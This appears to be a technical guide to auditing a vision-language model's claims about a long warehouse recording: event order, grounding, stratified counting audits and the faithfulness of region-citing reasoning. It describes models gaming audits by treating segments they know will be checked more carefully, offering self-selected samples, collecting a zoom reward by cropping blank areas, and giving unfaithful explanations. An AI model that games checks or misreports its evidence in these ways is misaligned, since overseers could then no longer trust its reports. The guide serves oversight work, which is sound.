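Video models usually receive only a sample of the frames. Here, the software sent one every two seconds, along with the sound. The frame at 3:12:40 shows the worker upright and the next one shows him on the floor, so he could have slipped at any time in between. The alarm starts at 3:12:40.2 in the audio, so he may have slipped just before it.

At this rate, it may be impossible to recover the order of two visible changes less than two seconds apart. The chance that a sampled frame falls between changes *d* seconds apart is *d*/2, which is 25% for half a second. A fall that takes half a second has a 75% chance of happening entirely between two frames, in which case the model has to infer it from the man on the floor.

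Many systems sample frames far less often. If a model took 64 evenly spaced frames from the whole ten-hour recording, it would get one about every nine minutes. In *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?*, Rahman (2026) found that Molmo2's own software sampled a median of 22 frames per clip, while Qwen3-VL's sampled 10 from the same clips. An overseer should look up the rate in the software's settings, since a model may report it incorrectly.

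The file itself has 15 frames per second. The analyst plays the clip from 3:12:30 and steps through it. The worker's foot slips at 3:12:41.4, which is 1.2 seconds, or 18 frames, after the alarm starts. Sound takes only 0.03 seconds to travel ten metres, but the soundtrack could be out of sync with the picture. To check, she finds a moment when someone drops a crate and confirms that the bang comes as it lands, so the alarm did start before the worker slipped.

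### Shuffled and reversed videos

A model can get the order of events right without using the order of the frames. People cook a meal before they serve it, so a model that recognises both steps can guess which came first. Researchers test for this by shuffling the frames and asking the same questions. According to *What Happens When* (2025), two versions of the model LLaVA-OneVision kept over 82% of their accuracy on nine benchmarks when the frames were shuffled.

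Part of the reason is that many benchmark questions don't depend on order. Rahman separated the question types in *TempCompass* (2024), a test built around videos that show the same things but differ in one respect, such as the direction of movement. Shuffling the frames lowered the scores of Molmo2 and Qwen3-VL models by 30 to 37 percentage points on questions about the order of events or how something changed. Scores fell by at most 5 points on questions about speed and about 1 point on questions about recognising an action. Even a question about order may need only one frame. *Before It Fades* (2026) describes a question about how a hiding game ends. The last frame is enough to answer it, and reversing the video barely changes the model's response.

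Reversing a clip is a sharper test when it changes the right answer. Rahman found that six of seven models tended to describe reversed clips as if they ran forward. Between 59% and 75% of their errors matched the forward version, compared with about 37% expected from random errors.

Rahman also separated two cues that normally agree, the order of the frames and the position code that each frame carries into the model. He reversed the frames but left each one its original code. Qwen3-VL mostly described the reversed events it was shown, while Molmo2 described the forward events. When the codes matched the reversed frames, Molmo2 reported the reversed events correctly. The two models had similar benchmark scores, so the scores did not reveal that they determine order in different ways.

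To avoid unnatural footage, Zhang, Cai and Lee (2024) built *Vinoground* from 500 pairs of real clips in which the same things happen in opposite orders, such as a man eating and then watching television, or watching television and then eating. GPT-4o, the best model at the time, matched both clips in a pair to the right captions 54.0% of the time, or 59.2% when told to reason step by step. Guessing would get 25%, and people got 93.4%. More frames helped only up to a point, and GPT-4o's score fell from 54.0% with 32 frames to 49.0% with 64.

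In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026) rearranged the steps in cooking videos. People answered 94.9% of questions about the new order correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro 69.1% and Qwen2.5-VL-72B 16.0%. The researchers also gave models false claims about the order of events, worded as if they came from a video expert. Gemini rejected 81.4% of these claims and Qwen3-VL-235B only 41.2%. Stronger models have since replaced these, but the analyst should still ask "which came first?" rather than "did the alarm come before the fall?", because the neutral question takes no extra work and doesn't suggest an order.

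She can also run a reversal test herself. In a reversed copy of her clip, the worker gets up off the floor and then the alarm goes quiet. If the model still reports an alarm followed by a fall, it is probably describing what usually happens.

### Right answer, wrong moment

A model can answer a question correctly but give a timestamp for the wrong part of the video. Xiao, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Can I Trust Your Answer?*, measured how often this happens on NExT-GQA, a set of questions about why, how and when things happened in videos of about 40 seconds. Annotators marked the segment needed to answer each question. These segments lasted seven seconds on average. An answer counts as grounded if at least half of the model's time span lies inside the marked segment.

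The most accurate model they tested answered 69.1% of the questions correctly, but only 15.8% of its answers were both correct and grounded. People scored 93.3% and 82.1%. When the researchers gave the model frames only from outside the marked segment, its accuracy fell only to 68.2%. A version trained without any video still reached 56.7%. The low grounding figure is partly an artefact, because for most models the researchers inferred the time spans from internal attention weights instead of asking for them.

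Newer models that state their own time spans also ground their answers poorly. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EG-VQA*, trained a small model to cite evidence. It answered 78.7% of NExT-GQA questions correctly, but only 23.3% of its answers were both correct and grounded. VideoChat-R1.5 had nearly the same accuracy (77.9%), with 9.1% both correct and grounded.

Their own benchmark has 11,838 open-ended questions and asks for each piece of evidence as a time span with a description. GPT-5.6 Luna gave fully correct answers to 39.6% of the questions about cause and 21.0% of those about order, while people did so for 51.7% and 57.7%. When a cited span had to overlap a reference span by at least half of their combined extent, Luna's F1 score was 22.4% and people's was 68.8%. When the required overlap was 70%, people's score dropped to 43.5%, so even careful viewers often disagree about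 where an event begins and ends.

These questions did require the video. The model that Huang and colleagues trained scored 42.7% with the correct video and 6.8% with an unrelated one, counting half marks for partly correct answers. Multiple-choice tests are easier to answer without the video. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 57.1% on one of them, MMVU, with no visual input.

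A span that passes these tests may still be too imprecise to show which event came first. A 30-second span for the alarm could be ten seconds early or late and still meet the usual overlap threshold of 0.5. The alarm and the fall are 1.2 seconds apart, so the analyst has to find the boundaries herself.

### No clip shows the cause

If the alarm caused the worker's fall, he would not have fallen at that moment without it. The recording shows only what happened with the alarm. He might have been startled and slipped, or he might have been about to slip anyway, and the two could look the same on video, so the video alone cannot establish that the alarm caused the fall.

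In a simulation, a computer can remove the alarm and run the scene again. Yi, Gan and colleagues (2019) used this ability in *CLEVRER*, a test built from synthetic videos of colliding objects. *Think before You Simulate* (2025) describes its counterfactual questions as asking which collisions would or would not happen if one object were missing. The models of 2019 described the scenes well but did poorly on the causal questions.

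Sadhu and Cooper (2026), in *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?*, tested newer models on 105 of the counterfactual questions, each with four options. They gave the models up to eight frames in order, the same frames shuffled, or no frames.

| Model, before further training | In order | Shuffled | No frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 66.7% | 67.6% | 16.2% |
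| Qwen3-VL-8B | 37.1% | 40.0% | 17.1% |

The models needed the frames but apparently did not need them in order. Training on this kind of question raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score by 4.8 points with the frames in order, which could be noise, and by 10.5 points with no frames. Models can evidently improve their scores on causal questions by learning patterns in the answers. Across this test and two sets of real videos, 38 of 41 comparisons showed no clear benefit from the correct order. But most were too imprecise to exclude a benefit of a few points, and shuffled frames still contain clues such as where each object ended up.

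Benchmarks of real footage can't check counterfactuals. Their "correct" cause is the one in the reference answer, so a high score shows that a model's explanations resemble those of the annotators or the reference text.

### What the analyst can point to

She can still look for events that make the cause more or less likely.

| What a clip can show | How far it supports the cause |
|---|---|
| The alarm started before he slipped | Makes it possible; the opposite order would rule it out |
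| He slipped 1.2 seconds after it started | Fits a reaction, but also fits a coincidence |
| He flinched or turned towards the alarm, then slipped | Shows that he noticed it; probably the best support a clip can give |
| Something touched him, or he stepped in oil | Suggests another cause, though the alarm may have made him hurry |
| A forklift hit the rack just before the alarm | Suggests that the impact caused both |
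| Twelve earlier alarms, and nobody fell | Shows that an alarm is not enough by itself; says little about this one |

Contact is much better evidence of cause when the claim is about a push. If a forklift touches a standing crate and the crate tips at once, few people would need more evidence that the forklift tipped it. It is harder to confirm from video that an alarm made a worker react, because the alarm acts through the worker's hearing and attention, which the camera doesn't record.

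Reaction time is more useful for ruling out a cause than for confirming one. Athletics officials call a false start if a sprinter moves within a tenth of a second of the gun, because they assume nobody can react that fast. If a man slips that soon after an alarm sounds, something else almost certainly caused the slip. At 15 frames per second, though, an analyst could barely measure a delay that short. A long delay doesn't rule the alarm out, because the man might hurry towards an exit and slip ten seconds later.

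**Earlier alarms** are weak evidence in either direction. If an alarm made somebody fall one time in twenty, twelve alarms would still have a 54% chance of passing without a fall. The timing does count against pure coincidence. If the fall was equally likely at any moment of the ten hours, the chance that it came within two seconds after one of the 13 alarms started is 26 seconds in 36,000, or about 1 in 1,400. This is not the chance that the alarm was harmless, which also depends on how often alarms make people fall, and that may be hardly ever. The timing also doesn't rule out that a forklift both set off the alarm and caused the fall by shaking the floor.

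In the clip, the worker turns his head towards the alarm and slips 1.2 seconds later. Nothing touches him. The analyst records this sequence and leaves the cause open until someone has asked the worker. His account would help, although he may not know why he slipped.

### Checks and the errors that pass them

| Access | What to check | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Each start comes before its end, both lie within the file, and the gap between the events is longer than the sampling interval | An invented event, or a real one with the wrong boundary |
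| A few clips | Each start, frame by frame, from several seconds earlier | A relevant event outside the clips |
| A delegated checker | Everything that happened in the minutes around the fall, in order | An event off camera, or a cause that the checker assumed |

The clip should include footage from before and after the cited seconds. If it begins at the stated start, it can't show whether the event was already under way, and it would leave out a possible earlier cause, such as a forklift hitting the rack ten seconds before. The analyst should choose how much footage to add, because a model that has already attributed the event to the alarm may cite only the part that fits. Before mentioning the alarm, she should ask the checker what happened, because someone who has heard the explanation will tend to see it in the footage.

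## Checking totals, durations and trends in long recordings

According to the report, the forklift made about 111 passes in ten hours, but the model attached only a few sample timestamps. The analyst asks it to go through the recording in 30-second segments and flag each one that contains a pass. The model flags 90 of the 1,200 segments, 21 fewer than the number of passes it reported.

Some passes will span two segments, so she counts each pass when the forklift's front wheels cross a line on the floor. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose no segment contains more than one crossing.

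As with the crates, checking the segments the model flagged can prove only a minimum number of passes. Any passes it missed would be in the 1,110 unflagged segments, so an audit has to sample those too.

### How much video a proof takes

*EgoSchema* (Mangalam, Akshkulakov and Malik, 2023) was the first paper to define certificate size for video. Its temporal certificate is the smallest set of clips a person would need to watch to be convinced that an answer is right, and the certificate's length is the combined length of those clips. The certificate for "exactly 111 passes" covers all ten hours.

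*EgoSchema* is a benchmark of over 5,000 multiple-choice questions about three-minute clips that people filmed while going about their daily lives. In a sample of 100 questions, the median certificate was about 100 seconds long, more than half the clip.

The length also depends on what the viewer already knows. Mangalam and colleagues give the example of a ten-second clip of someone skiing, from a dataset in which every clip shows exactly one of 400 actions. A viewer who knows this needs only a fraction of a second to confirm the label, but one who doesn't has to watch all ten seconds to rule out the other 399 actions. Similarly, if a reliable key log showed that the forklift ran only between noon and two, the certificate for the exact total would shorten from ten hours to two.

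A model can sometimes guess the right answer even when a question has a long certificate. *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026), a survey, reports that a language model with no video scored 31.3% on EgoSchema, where chance is 20%, and that a model with a single frame scored about 51%. On EgoTempo, a later benchmark whose questions require the whole video, the single-frame model scored 9.1%. A correct answer about a long recording is therefore weak evidence that the model used all of it.

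### Auditing both groups

The analyst draws 30 flagged and 111 unflagged segments at random and watches them, which takes about 70 minutes.

| Segments | Number | Opened | With a pass | Estimated passes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 30 | 27 | 81 | 66 to 87 |
| Unflagged | 1,110 | 111 | 3 | 30 | 6 to 85 |
| Total | 1,200 | 141 | 30 | 111 | 83 to 166 |

This is a stratified sample. She samples each group separately and scales the result up to the group's size, so 27 out of 30 becomes 81 out of 90, and 3 out of 111 becomes 30 out of 1,110.

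Three passes in 111 segments is a rate of 2.7%, but the 95% interval runs from 0.56% to 7.7%. If the true rate were 0.56%, a sample of this size would contain three or more passes only 2.5% of the time, and at 7.7% it would contain three or fewer just as rarely. Multiplying both limits by 1,110 gives 6 to 85 missed passes.

To combine the groups, she squares the distance from each estimate to its limit, adds the squares and takes the square root. The lower distances, 15 and 24, combine to 28, and the upper distances, 6 and 55, combine to 55.

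Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the unflagged segments, because each pass she finds there counts as ten, while each pass she finds in the flagged segments counts as only three. Even if she opened the other 60 flagged segments and confirmed exactly 81 passes, the interval for the total would still be 87 to 166. The report's figure of 111 is consistent with the audit, but 90 or 150 would be too, and its exact match with the audit's estimate is partly luck.

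Splitting the recording into two groups was still worthwhile, because drawing all 141 segments from the recording as a whole would have raised the typical error in her total from 18 passes to about 29. The most efficient allocation samples each group in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its counts. Here that would be 18 flagged and 123 unflagged segments, which is close to what she used.

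A more refined method needs a score for each segment, not just a flag. In *DISCount*, Perez, Maji and Sheldon (2023) ran a detector over a whole collection of images and had people check a random sample, with each image's chance of selection proportional to its detected count. They then multiplied the detector's total by the average ratio of true count to detected count in the sample. For birds in radar images and damaged buildings in satellite images, this took 9 to 12 times less checking than a plain random sample. But the estimate is unbiased only if every image that contains something has some chance of selection, so they add a small amount to any count of zero. An audit of flagged segments alone breaks that condition and would settle on 81 passes however many segments the analyst opened.

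The person watching can also make mistakes. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints*, a paper on confirming that a disease has become rare, gives a correction that applies directly here. Suppose the viewer catches 90% of real passes and reports a pass in 1% of empty segments. A true rate of *p* would produce an observed rate of 0.01 + 0.89*p*. An observed rate of 2.7% therefore means a true rate of 1.9%, or 21 missed passes instead of 30. When passes are rare, even a few false reports distort the estimate, so someone should look twice at every pass found in an unflagged segment.

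### When the audit finds nothing

Even if none of the 111 unflagged segments had contained a pass, the analyst could not have concluded that the model missed no passes. If a share *p* of segments contain a pass, the chance of finding none in *n* random segments is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. This gives the rule of three, which sets the 95% upper limit on *p* at 3/*n* when *n* random checks find nothing. Medical researchers use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30.

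For 111 empty segments the limit is 2.7%, so the model could still have missed as many as 30 passes.

She can also use the rule to choose the sample size:

segments to open = 3 × unflagged segments / most misses she can accept

To show that the model missed no more than 10 passes, she would have to check 333 segments, nearly three hours of video, and find no missed passes. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

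This only works if she expects to find nothing. If the model had missed 30 passes, 333 segments would contain about nine of them, and she would have to calculate an interval as before. Estimating the number of misses to within about 10 would take about 600 segments, or five hours. With a model that misses this much, it probably makes more sense to get a better list first and audit that.

### Why the overseer draws the sample

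All of these formulas assume that the analyst opened segments at random. If she asked a model to pick "representative" empty segments, it might well offer the ones it is most confident about, such as a dark, motionless warehouse during the lunch break, and the passes it missed would be in other segments. She could open 111 of the model's picks, find nothing and apply the rule of three, but the resulting limit would be invalid.

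The model should hand over its complete list before she draws any numbers, because a model given her selection in advance could process those segments more carefully than the rest. An overseer with only text can also draw the numbers, then send them to someone who can watch the clips. It helps to mix the flagged and unflagged segments without labels, so that the viewer doesn't know which ones the model flagged.

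Evenly spaced segments can be a poor substitute. Every tenth segment is one every five minutes, so if the forklift works on a five-minute cycle, the sample could include every pass or none.

### How well models count over time

Published results for real models are mostly worse than the invented model's, which missed 27% of the passes. *Diagnosing Long-Video Quantitative Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs via Enumeration and Counting* (Tsuchiya, Miyanishi and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 1,699 questions about 152 videos, each longer than 30 minutes. The models had to answer each question with a number or a list, and cite the times of their evidence. The best model at counting, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the exact number 23.7% of the time, compared with 83.0% for people. On the list questions, it found 60% of the correct items, and 55% of the items it listed were correct.

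These models are from 2025 or earlier and saw only a sample of each video. The commercial ones received 128 frames and a transcript. For a video of average length (57 minutes), that is one frame every 27 seconds, so a pass lasting eight seconds would fall between frames about 70% of the time. Giving Gemini 2.5 Flash more frames improved its accuracy up to a point, then reduced it. Accuracy also dropped as the number of separate pieces of evidence grew, which suggests that a total made of 111 of them would be hard to get right.

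Sparse frames only partly explain counting errors. *RepProbe* (Khoshnoodi and Bargal, 2026) tested models on clips cut from exercise videos, each with 1 to 20 repetitions of a movement. On clips with 14 to 20 repetitions, the best of seven general models came within one of the correct count 22.2% of the time, compared with 65.6% for a specialist counting program. Even when Qwen3-VL-8B received eight frames for every repetition, its average error rose from 2.9 at five repetitions to 7.9 at twenty.

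A simple classifier applied to a model's internal state recovered the count much more accurately than the model's own answers did, because the answers clustered on a few numbers. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *PushupBench* that weaker models score points by giving the most common count. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the stronger models, gave the exact count for 42.1% of their clips, which last 37 seconds on average.

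These results favor asking about short segments over asking one question about the whole recording. Qwen3-VL-8B's count was within one of the correct number on 62.9% of clips with up to six repetitions, but on only 4.9% of clips with 14 or more. If each segment contains at most one or two of the events being counted, the model only has to give small counts, and a program can add them up.

Similar problems occur with sound. *TAG-Bench* (Dai, Shu and colleagues, 2026) asked 21 systems to find every interval in a recording that matched a description. For 387 descriptions, the sound occurred more than once, about four times on average. No system returned the right number of intervals for more than 13.2% of these, and all tended to return too few. Answers without a usable timestamp counted as zero intervals. This exaggerates the shortfall for some systems but hardly affects Gemini 3.1 Pro, which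 almost always gave a usable timestamp.

Searching a long recording works better than counting events in it. *ReListen* (Hsu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses an audio model to go through an hour-long recording in overlapping 20-second windows and score each for how likely it is to help answer the question. On one benchmark, the best minute of audio overlapped the marked evidence for 88.5% of questions. That is good enough for a question with one answer somewhere in the hour, but not for a total, because a single overlap counts as success and a total requires every occurrence. An auditor might still be able to use the window scores as the scores that *DISCount* needs.

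### Durations

The total time the forklift spends in view depends on when each pass starts and ends, so errors in those times can add up. Suppose there are 111 passes of eight seconds each, 888 seconds in all. If the model starts each pass a second early and ends it a second late, its total is 1,110 seconds, 25% too high. If the errors are random, with a typical size of one second, most of them cancel and the total is off by only about 15 seconds. The analyst should therefore check a few start and end times to see whether the errors consistently lengthen or shorten the passes.

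Missing an interval can throw off a total duration more than misplacing its boundaries. Ahia, Bartelds and colleagues (2025), in *BLAB*, asked models how long one panelist spoke during a podcast, where the correct answer was 1,160 seconds. With one prompt, the model cited two stretches of speech and added them up to 1,250 seconds. With another, it cited a single stretch of 965 seconds. The boundaries behind the first total were wrong, but the total was only 8% off and the arithmetic was right, so an overseer with only the text would have had no reason to doubt it.

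In that study, the two Gemini 2.0 models gave the duration of an event to within two seconds less than 5% of the time on recordings averaging about 50 minutes. On clips of up to 30 seconds, the better of the two did so 36% of the time. Both models are now old, but the gap is another reason to measure short pieces and add up the results.

The analyst can also estimate a duration without any boundaries. She picks 400 random moments in the ten hours and looks at one frame for each, which takes about 33 minutes at five seconds a frame. If the forklift is visible in 10 frames, it was in view for about 2.5% of the time, or 15 minutes. The 95% interval is wide, at 7 to 27 minutes, but the estimate doesn't depend on the model.

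### Frequencies

A frequency is a count divided by a length of time, and either can be wrong. If the camera froze for two of the ten hours, the rate for 111 passes is 13.9 an hour instead of 11.1.

The count depends on what separates one event from the next. A forklift that stops halfway, reverses and drives on might count as one pass or two, and a model may merge two forklifts that follow each other closely. *SVUBench* (2026) shows a model splitting an event while counting how often a person places an object on a table. The model reported the fifth placement at 27 seconds and a sixth at 31, when only five had occurred. In audio, separating events seems to be the main difficulty. *UNICBench* (2026) found large errors even when the correct count was a single digit, especially for conversation, where people pause and talk over each other.

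A written rule settles most of these cases. Tsuchiya and colleagues told their annotators to merge repeated appearances less than five seconds apart. If a model reports passes at 14:00:02, 14:00:09 and 14:00:21, the count is three under a five-second rule, two under a ten-second rule and one under a fifteen-second rule. An overseer with only text can recount the whole list under each rule. If the total hardly changes, she needn't worry about which rule to use.

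Claims about position in a sequence, such as what the forklift carried on its tenth pass, are even more prone to error. A single earlier miss or false alarm shifts every later number by one. If a model finds 73% of passes and its misses are independent, it has only about a 4% chance of finding all of the first ten.

### Trends

If the report had added that forklift traffic fell during the day, the apparent fall may have come from a change in the model's error rate, because the light faded or somebody knocked the camera. Perez and colleagues note that building-damage detectors get worse in regions and disasters they were not trained on, and dusk could have a similar effect on a forklift detector.

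| | First five hours (light) | Last five hours (dark) |
|---|---|---|
| True passes | 56 | 55 |
| Real passes that the model flagged | 50 | 31 |
| The same, scaled up by one overall correction | 69 | 42 |

The list shows a 38% fall although traffic barely changed. The audit of the whole day would not reveal the mistake. It gives a correct total of 111, but scaling both halves up to match that total leaves the false trend unchanged.

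The analyst therefore has to audit each period separately, dividing the recording where conditions changed rather than at round hours. Suppose that 55 of her 111 unflagged segments came from the light half and contained no passes, while the 56 from the dark half contained all three. The rule of three also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out for drug trials, and by that rule the light half could contain up to 30 missed passes. The estimate for the dark half is also 30, with an interval of 6 to 84. She can't tell from this whether traffic fell, rose or stayed the same, so she would need a much larger sample from each half.

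*DISCount* can estimate counts for several periods from one sample, and does so for quarterly bird counts. It puts more of the checks where the detector reports more, which is the best division if the detector's errors vary equally in every period, but they don't when the trend is false. The model reports the fewest passes in the dark, where it misses the most, so the analyst should open more segments there than a division based on the model's list would assign.

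## Checking reasoning that cites a region at each step

The model's case for calling a stack of crates unsafe has four steps:

1. The stack leans to the right (a box around the stack).
2. The pallet under it is broken (a box around the pallet).
3. The stack has no strap (a box around its upper crates).
4. A leaning, unstrapped stack on a broken pallet could fall, so this one is unsafe (no box).

The analyst can open three crops and check three observations, which is much better than having only a verdict. But the finished chain can read the same whether the model used what was in each region or produced an answer first and then added boxes that look right.

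### How a model comes to cite regions

An overseer can ask the model for one observation per step, with a box for each. The model then writes the coordinates but isn't shown what is in the box, though some systems return the box's contents to the model before it continues.

Wang, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *VGR*, trained a model that does this in four stages:

1. Software cuts the image into tiles, and a vision encoder turns each tile into numerical features. The software stores these as a map of the whole image.
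2. The model reasons in text. To look at something again, it writes an opening marker, the four coordinates of a box and a closing marker.
3. The software copies the features for that area from the map and inserts them after the closing marker.
4. The model continues its reasoning with those features added to its input.

To make training examples, the researchers prompted a large model to write reasoning chains with boxes, then checked the format, the final answer and whether each cropped area matched its label. 14% of the chains passed. A smaller model trained on those chains then wrote more, of which 40% passed. These checks catch a box around the wrong thing, but they don't test whether the answer followed from the boxes. For some questions, the researchers inserted the correct answer and revised the reasoning to fit it.

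On ChartQA, a test about charts, the finished model scored 67.7, up from 58.7 for its base model. A version that got no features back scored 66.2, so most of the gain didn't come from the returned features.

In *DeepEyes*, by Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), the model either answers or gives coordinates after each piece of reasoning, and the software cuts that area from the original image and adds it to the conversation. The model learned this by trial and error, without example reasoning chains. It earned a reward for a correct answer, another for the right format, and a bonus if the answer was correct and it had zoomed in at least once. Its accuracy on V\*, a test about small objects in large photographs, was 90.1%, up from 71.2% for the model it started from.

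The bonus doesn't depend on where the model zooms, so a model that can answer correctly without zooming can still get the bonus by cropping a blank wall.

### Four questions about a cited step

*On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for a faithful chain of text and crops. Causal consistency means that the text and the crops both influence the answer. Information sufficiency means that the text alone and the crops alone each carry enough information to reach the correct answer.

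Those conditions apply to a whole chain, but an overseer has to accept or reject one step at a time, so she needs four separate checks.

| Question | How to check | How the pallet step could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Does the region contain what the step says? | Open the crop | The "crack" is a shadow |
| Is it relevant? | Ask whether the conclusion would be weaker without it | The broken pallet is leaning against the stack, not holding it up |
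| Is it sufficient for the step? | Show someone only the crop and ask what it establishes | The crop shows a broken board but not what stands on it |
| Did the answer depend on it? | Cover the region and ask again | The model still reports a broken pallet |

### Does the region contain what the step says?

A judge can check the steps of a chain against the image even without boxes. In *Journey Before Destination*, Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) had Claude 4 Sonnet split chains into perception steps, which describe the image, and reasoning steps, which draw conclusions. Claude then marked each perception step as faithful to the image or not. The chains came from four models with 7 billion parameters each.

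For one of these, ThinkLite-VL, the share of unfaithful perception steps was 8.4%, 13.4% and 22.0% on three benchmarks. If errors were independent, a 13.4% rate would mean that three observations in a row were all right only 65% of the time. The judge's counts of perception steps had a correlation of 0.93 with those of two human annotators, but the correlation for unfaithful steps was only 0.69, so these rates are approximate.

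The researchers also tried to repair the chains by having a stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, flag bad steps for ThinkLite-VL to rewrite. This cut the unfaithful share from 8.4% to 1.7% on one benchmark. When ThinkLite-VL flagged its own steps, the share fell only to 6.5%. The stronger checker and the final judge are both Claude models and may overlook the same errors, which would make the 1.7% figure too low. Of 5,532 flagged steps in one count, 2,217 were still wrong after three rewrites.

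A crop should make such errors rarer, since the model gets a closer view just before it describes the region. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*. They replaced the first crop a model requested on V\* with either a crop that showed the target or a random crop that didn't show it, then read what the model wrote next.

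| Model | Claimed to see an absent target | Denied seeing a visible target |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 98.8% | 1.6% |
| PixelReasoner | 56.9% | 2.3% |
| CodeV | 0.7% | 87.9% |

DeepEyes reported the target almost regardless of what the crop showed. CodeV, whose training explicitly rewards zooming into the right region, usually reported no target when one was there. DeepEyes would have looked excellent on a test that used only crops containing the target, as would CodeV on a test that used only crops without it.

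Models also make these mistakes with their own crops. The published error rates imply that DeepEyes' first crop missed the target about 28% of the time, and in 94.1% of those cases the model still claimed to see it. A sentence such as "the crop shows a broken pallet" is therefore a claim for the overseer to check, even when the model has just received the crop.

### Is it relevant, and is it enough?

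Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether the crops that models used on V\* supported the models' answers. It judged that DeepEyes' crops did so in 50.0% of cases. In a separate test, GPT-4o tried to answer each question from the crops alone and succeeded 59.4% of the time. For Pixel-Reasoner, the figures were 26.2% and 41.0%. The second figure may be higher for both models because the crops sometimes showed the right answer when the model gave a wrong one, or because GPT-4o sometimes guessed correctly.

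DeepEyes' crops were sufficient for 85.4% of questions about an object's attributes but only 19.4% of questions about spatial relations. A spatial relation involves at least two objects, and a close crop of one usually leaves out the other.

Tighter crops aren't necessarily better. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which scores crops and answers separately, found that Qwen3-VL models tended to use fairly large crops that included all the evidence. The 32-billion-parameter version combined good crops with correct answers, while DeepEyes' tighter crops did not lead to better reasoning. For the pallet, the analyst wants one view that includes the broken board, the rest of the pallet and the bottom crate.

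### Did the answer depend on the region?

To test causal consistency, Liu and colleagues changed either the text or the crops in a finished chain and kept the other the same. They had GPT-4o insert small mistakes into the text, or swapped each crop for one that barely overlapped the original. The table shows the change in the models' accuracy, in percentage points. HR-Bench 8K is another test with very large images.

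| Model | Test | Mistakes in the text | Wrong crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | V\* | −13.1 | −1.1 |
| DeepEyes | HR-Bench 8K | −9.0 | +0.1 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | V\* | −8.2 | −1.6 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | HR-Bench 8K | −3.2 | −0.6 |

All four changes from mistakes in the text were statistically clear, but none of the changes from wrong crops was. The models' answers evidently depended mainly on the text.

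This doesn't prove that the original crops were useless. The text the researchers kept may already have described what those crops showed, and the models still had the full image. The scores are also net changes, so answers that became wrong could cancel out answers that became right. The test by Zhao and colleagues avoids the problem with the text because it examines the first thing a model writes after the swap. DeepEyes did very badly on that test too.

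A model's explanation can also leave out something that affected its answer. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (September 2026) tested eight open models for this. The researchers used an image editor to remove one object from each picture, which gave 5,307 usable image-question pairs, then compared the answers and checked whether the explanations mentioned the object. Across all models and conditions, removing the object changed the top answer 10,850 times, and the explanations mentioned the object in 47% of those cases.

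Part of the gap comes from the editing. One model changed 13.8% of its answers when the editor removed an object, but it also changed 8.0% when the editor redrew pictures without removing anything, so many of the changes may have had nothing to do with the object. Still, whether an explanation mentioned an object correlated only weakly with how much removing it shifted the answer probabilities. The correlation averaged 0.20 and 0.13 on the two datasets when models explained first, and 0.30 and 0.26 when they answered first. It was lower for all eight models when they explained first.

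The paper's simpler pass-or-fail score was between 0.86 and 0.96 for every model. It counts a failure only if removing an object changes the answer and the explanation omits that object. Most removals don't change the answer, so they pass whatever the explanation says. An overseer who hears that explanations are "95% consistent" should ask how often the answer changed.

She can run a similar test by covering cited regions with grey rectangles and asking again in a new conversation. If she covers only the pallet and the verdict stays "unsafe", that proves little, because the lean and the missing strap may be reason enough, so she also has to cover all three regions together. If the model still calls the stack unsafe, it is relying on something it didn't cite or on a general impression of warehouses. Covering an uncited area of the same size shows whether the rectangles themselves affect the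 answer.

Giving the model only the cropped regions is a different test from covering them, because it removes the surroundings instead of the evidence. *Evidence-Aligned Multimodal On-Policy Self-Distillation for Fine-Grained Visual Understanding* (2026) measured how much cropping and covering each affected each word of a model's response, and found that the two patterns of effects differed by 42% to 44%, where 0% would mean they were identical.

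If the crops prove three defects, an overseer doesn't need to know whether the model's answer depended on them. That dependence matters for the parts she takes on trust, such as crops she hasn't opened and the weighing in the last step. If a model reports a broken pallet whatever the picture shows, she has no reason to believe its report on the next stack.

### Training models to cite faithfully

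Liu and colleagues blame the usual reward, which encourages a model to include crops without checking what is in them. They replaced it with

reward = accuracy + format + α × s × (average crop size / this crop size)

where *s* is 1 if another model can answer correctly from the crops alone and 0 if it can't, and α sets the weight. The average is taken over the model's attempts at the same question, so smaller crops earn more. Without that last factor, crops grew until some covered the whole image, which is sufficient for any claim but no help to an overseer who can't view a whole image.

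The resulting model's crops were sufficient on 75.9% of V\* questions, compared with 41.0% for Pixel-Reasoner, the system it was based on. On HR-Bench 8K, they were sufficient on only 44.7%. Its answers also depended somewhat more on the crops, since wrong crops lowered its accuracy on V\* by 3.7 points. Mistakes in the text lowered it by 17.8 points, so the crops had improved much more than the model's use of them.

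Zhao and colleagues instead suspect the training questions. When they repeated DeepEyes' training, the model's accuracy on V\* *without* zooming rose from 71.9% to 83.3%, but the rate at which it reported absent targets as present rose from 51.7% to 100%. If a model can answer without the crop, training gives it no incentive to describe the crop correctly. They therefore trained only on questions that the current model answered more accurately with the correct crop than with the whole image alone, and rewarded it for not zooming when zooming was unnecessary.

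In some pictures, they also hid the evidence needed to answer the question, so that the right response was to call the question unanswerable. In matching pictures, they made the same edit somewhere irrelevant, so that the presence of an edit did not reveal whether the question could be answered.

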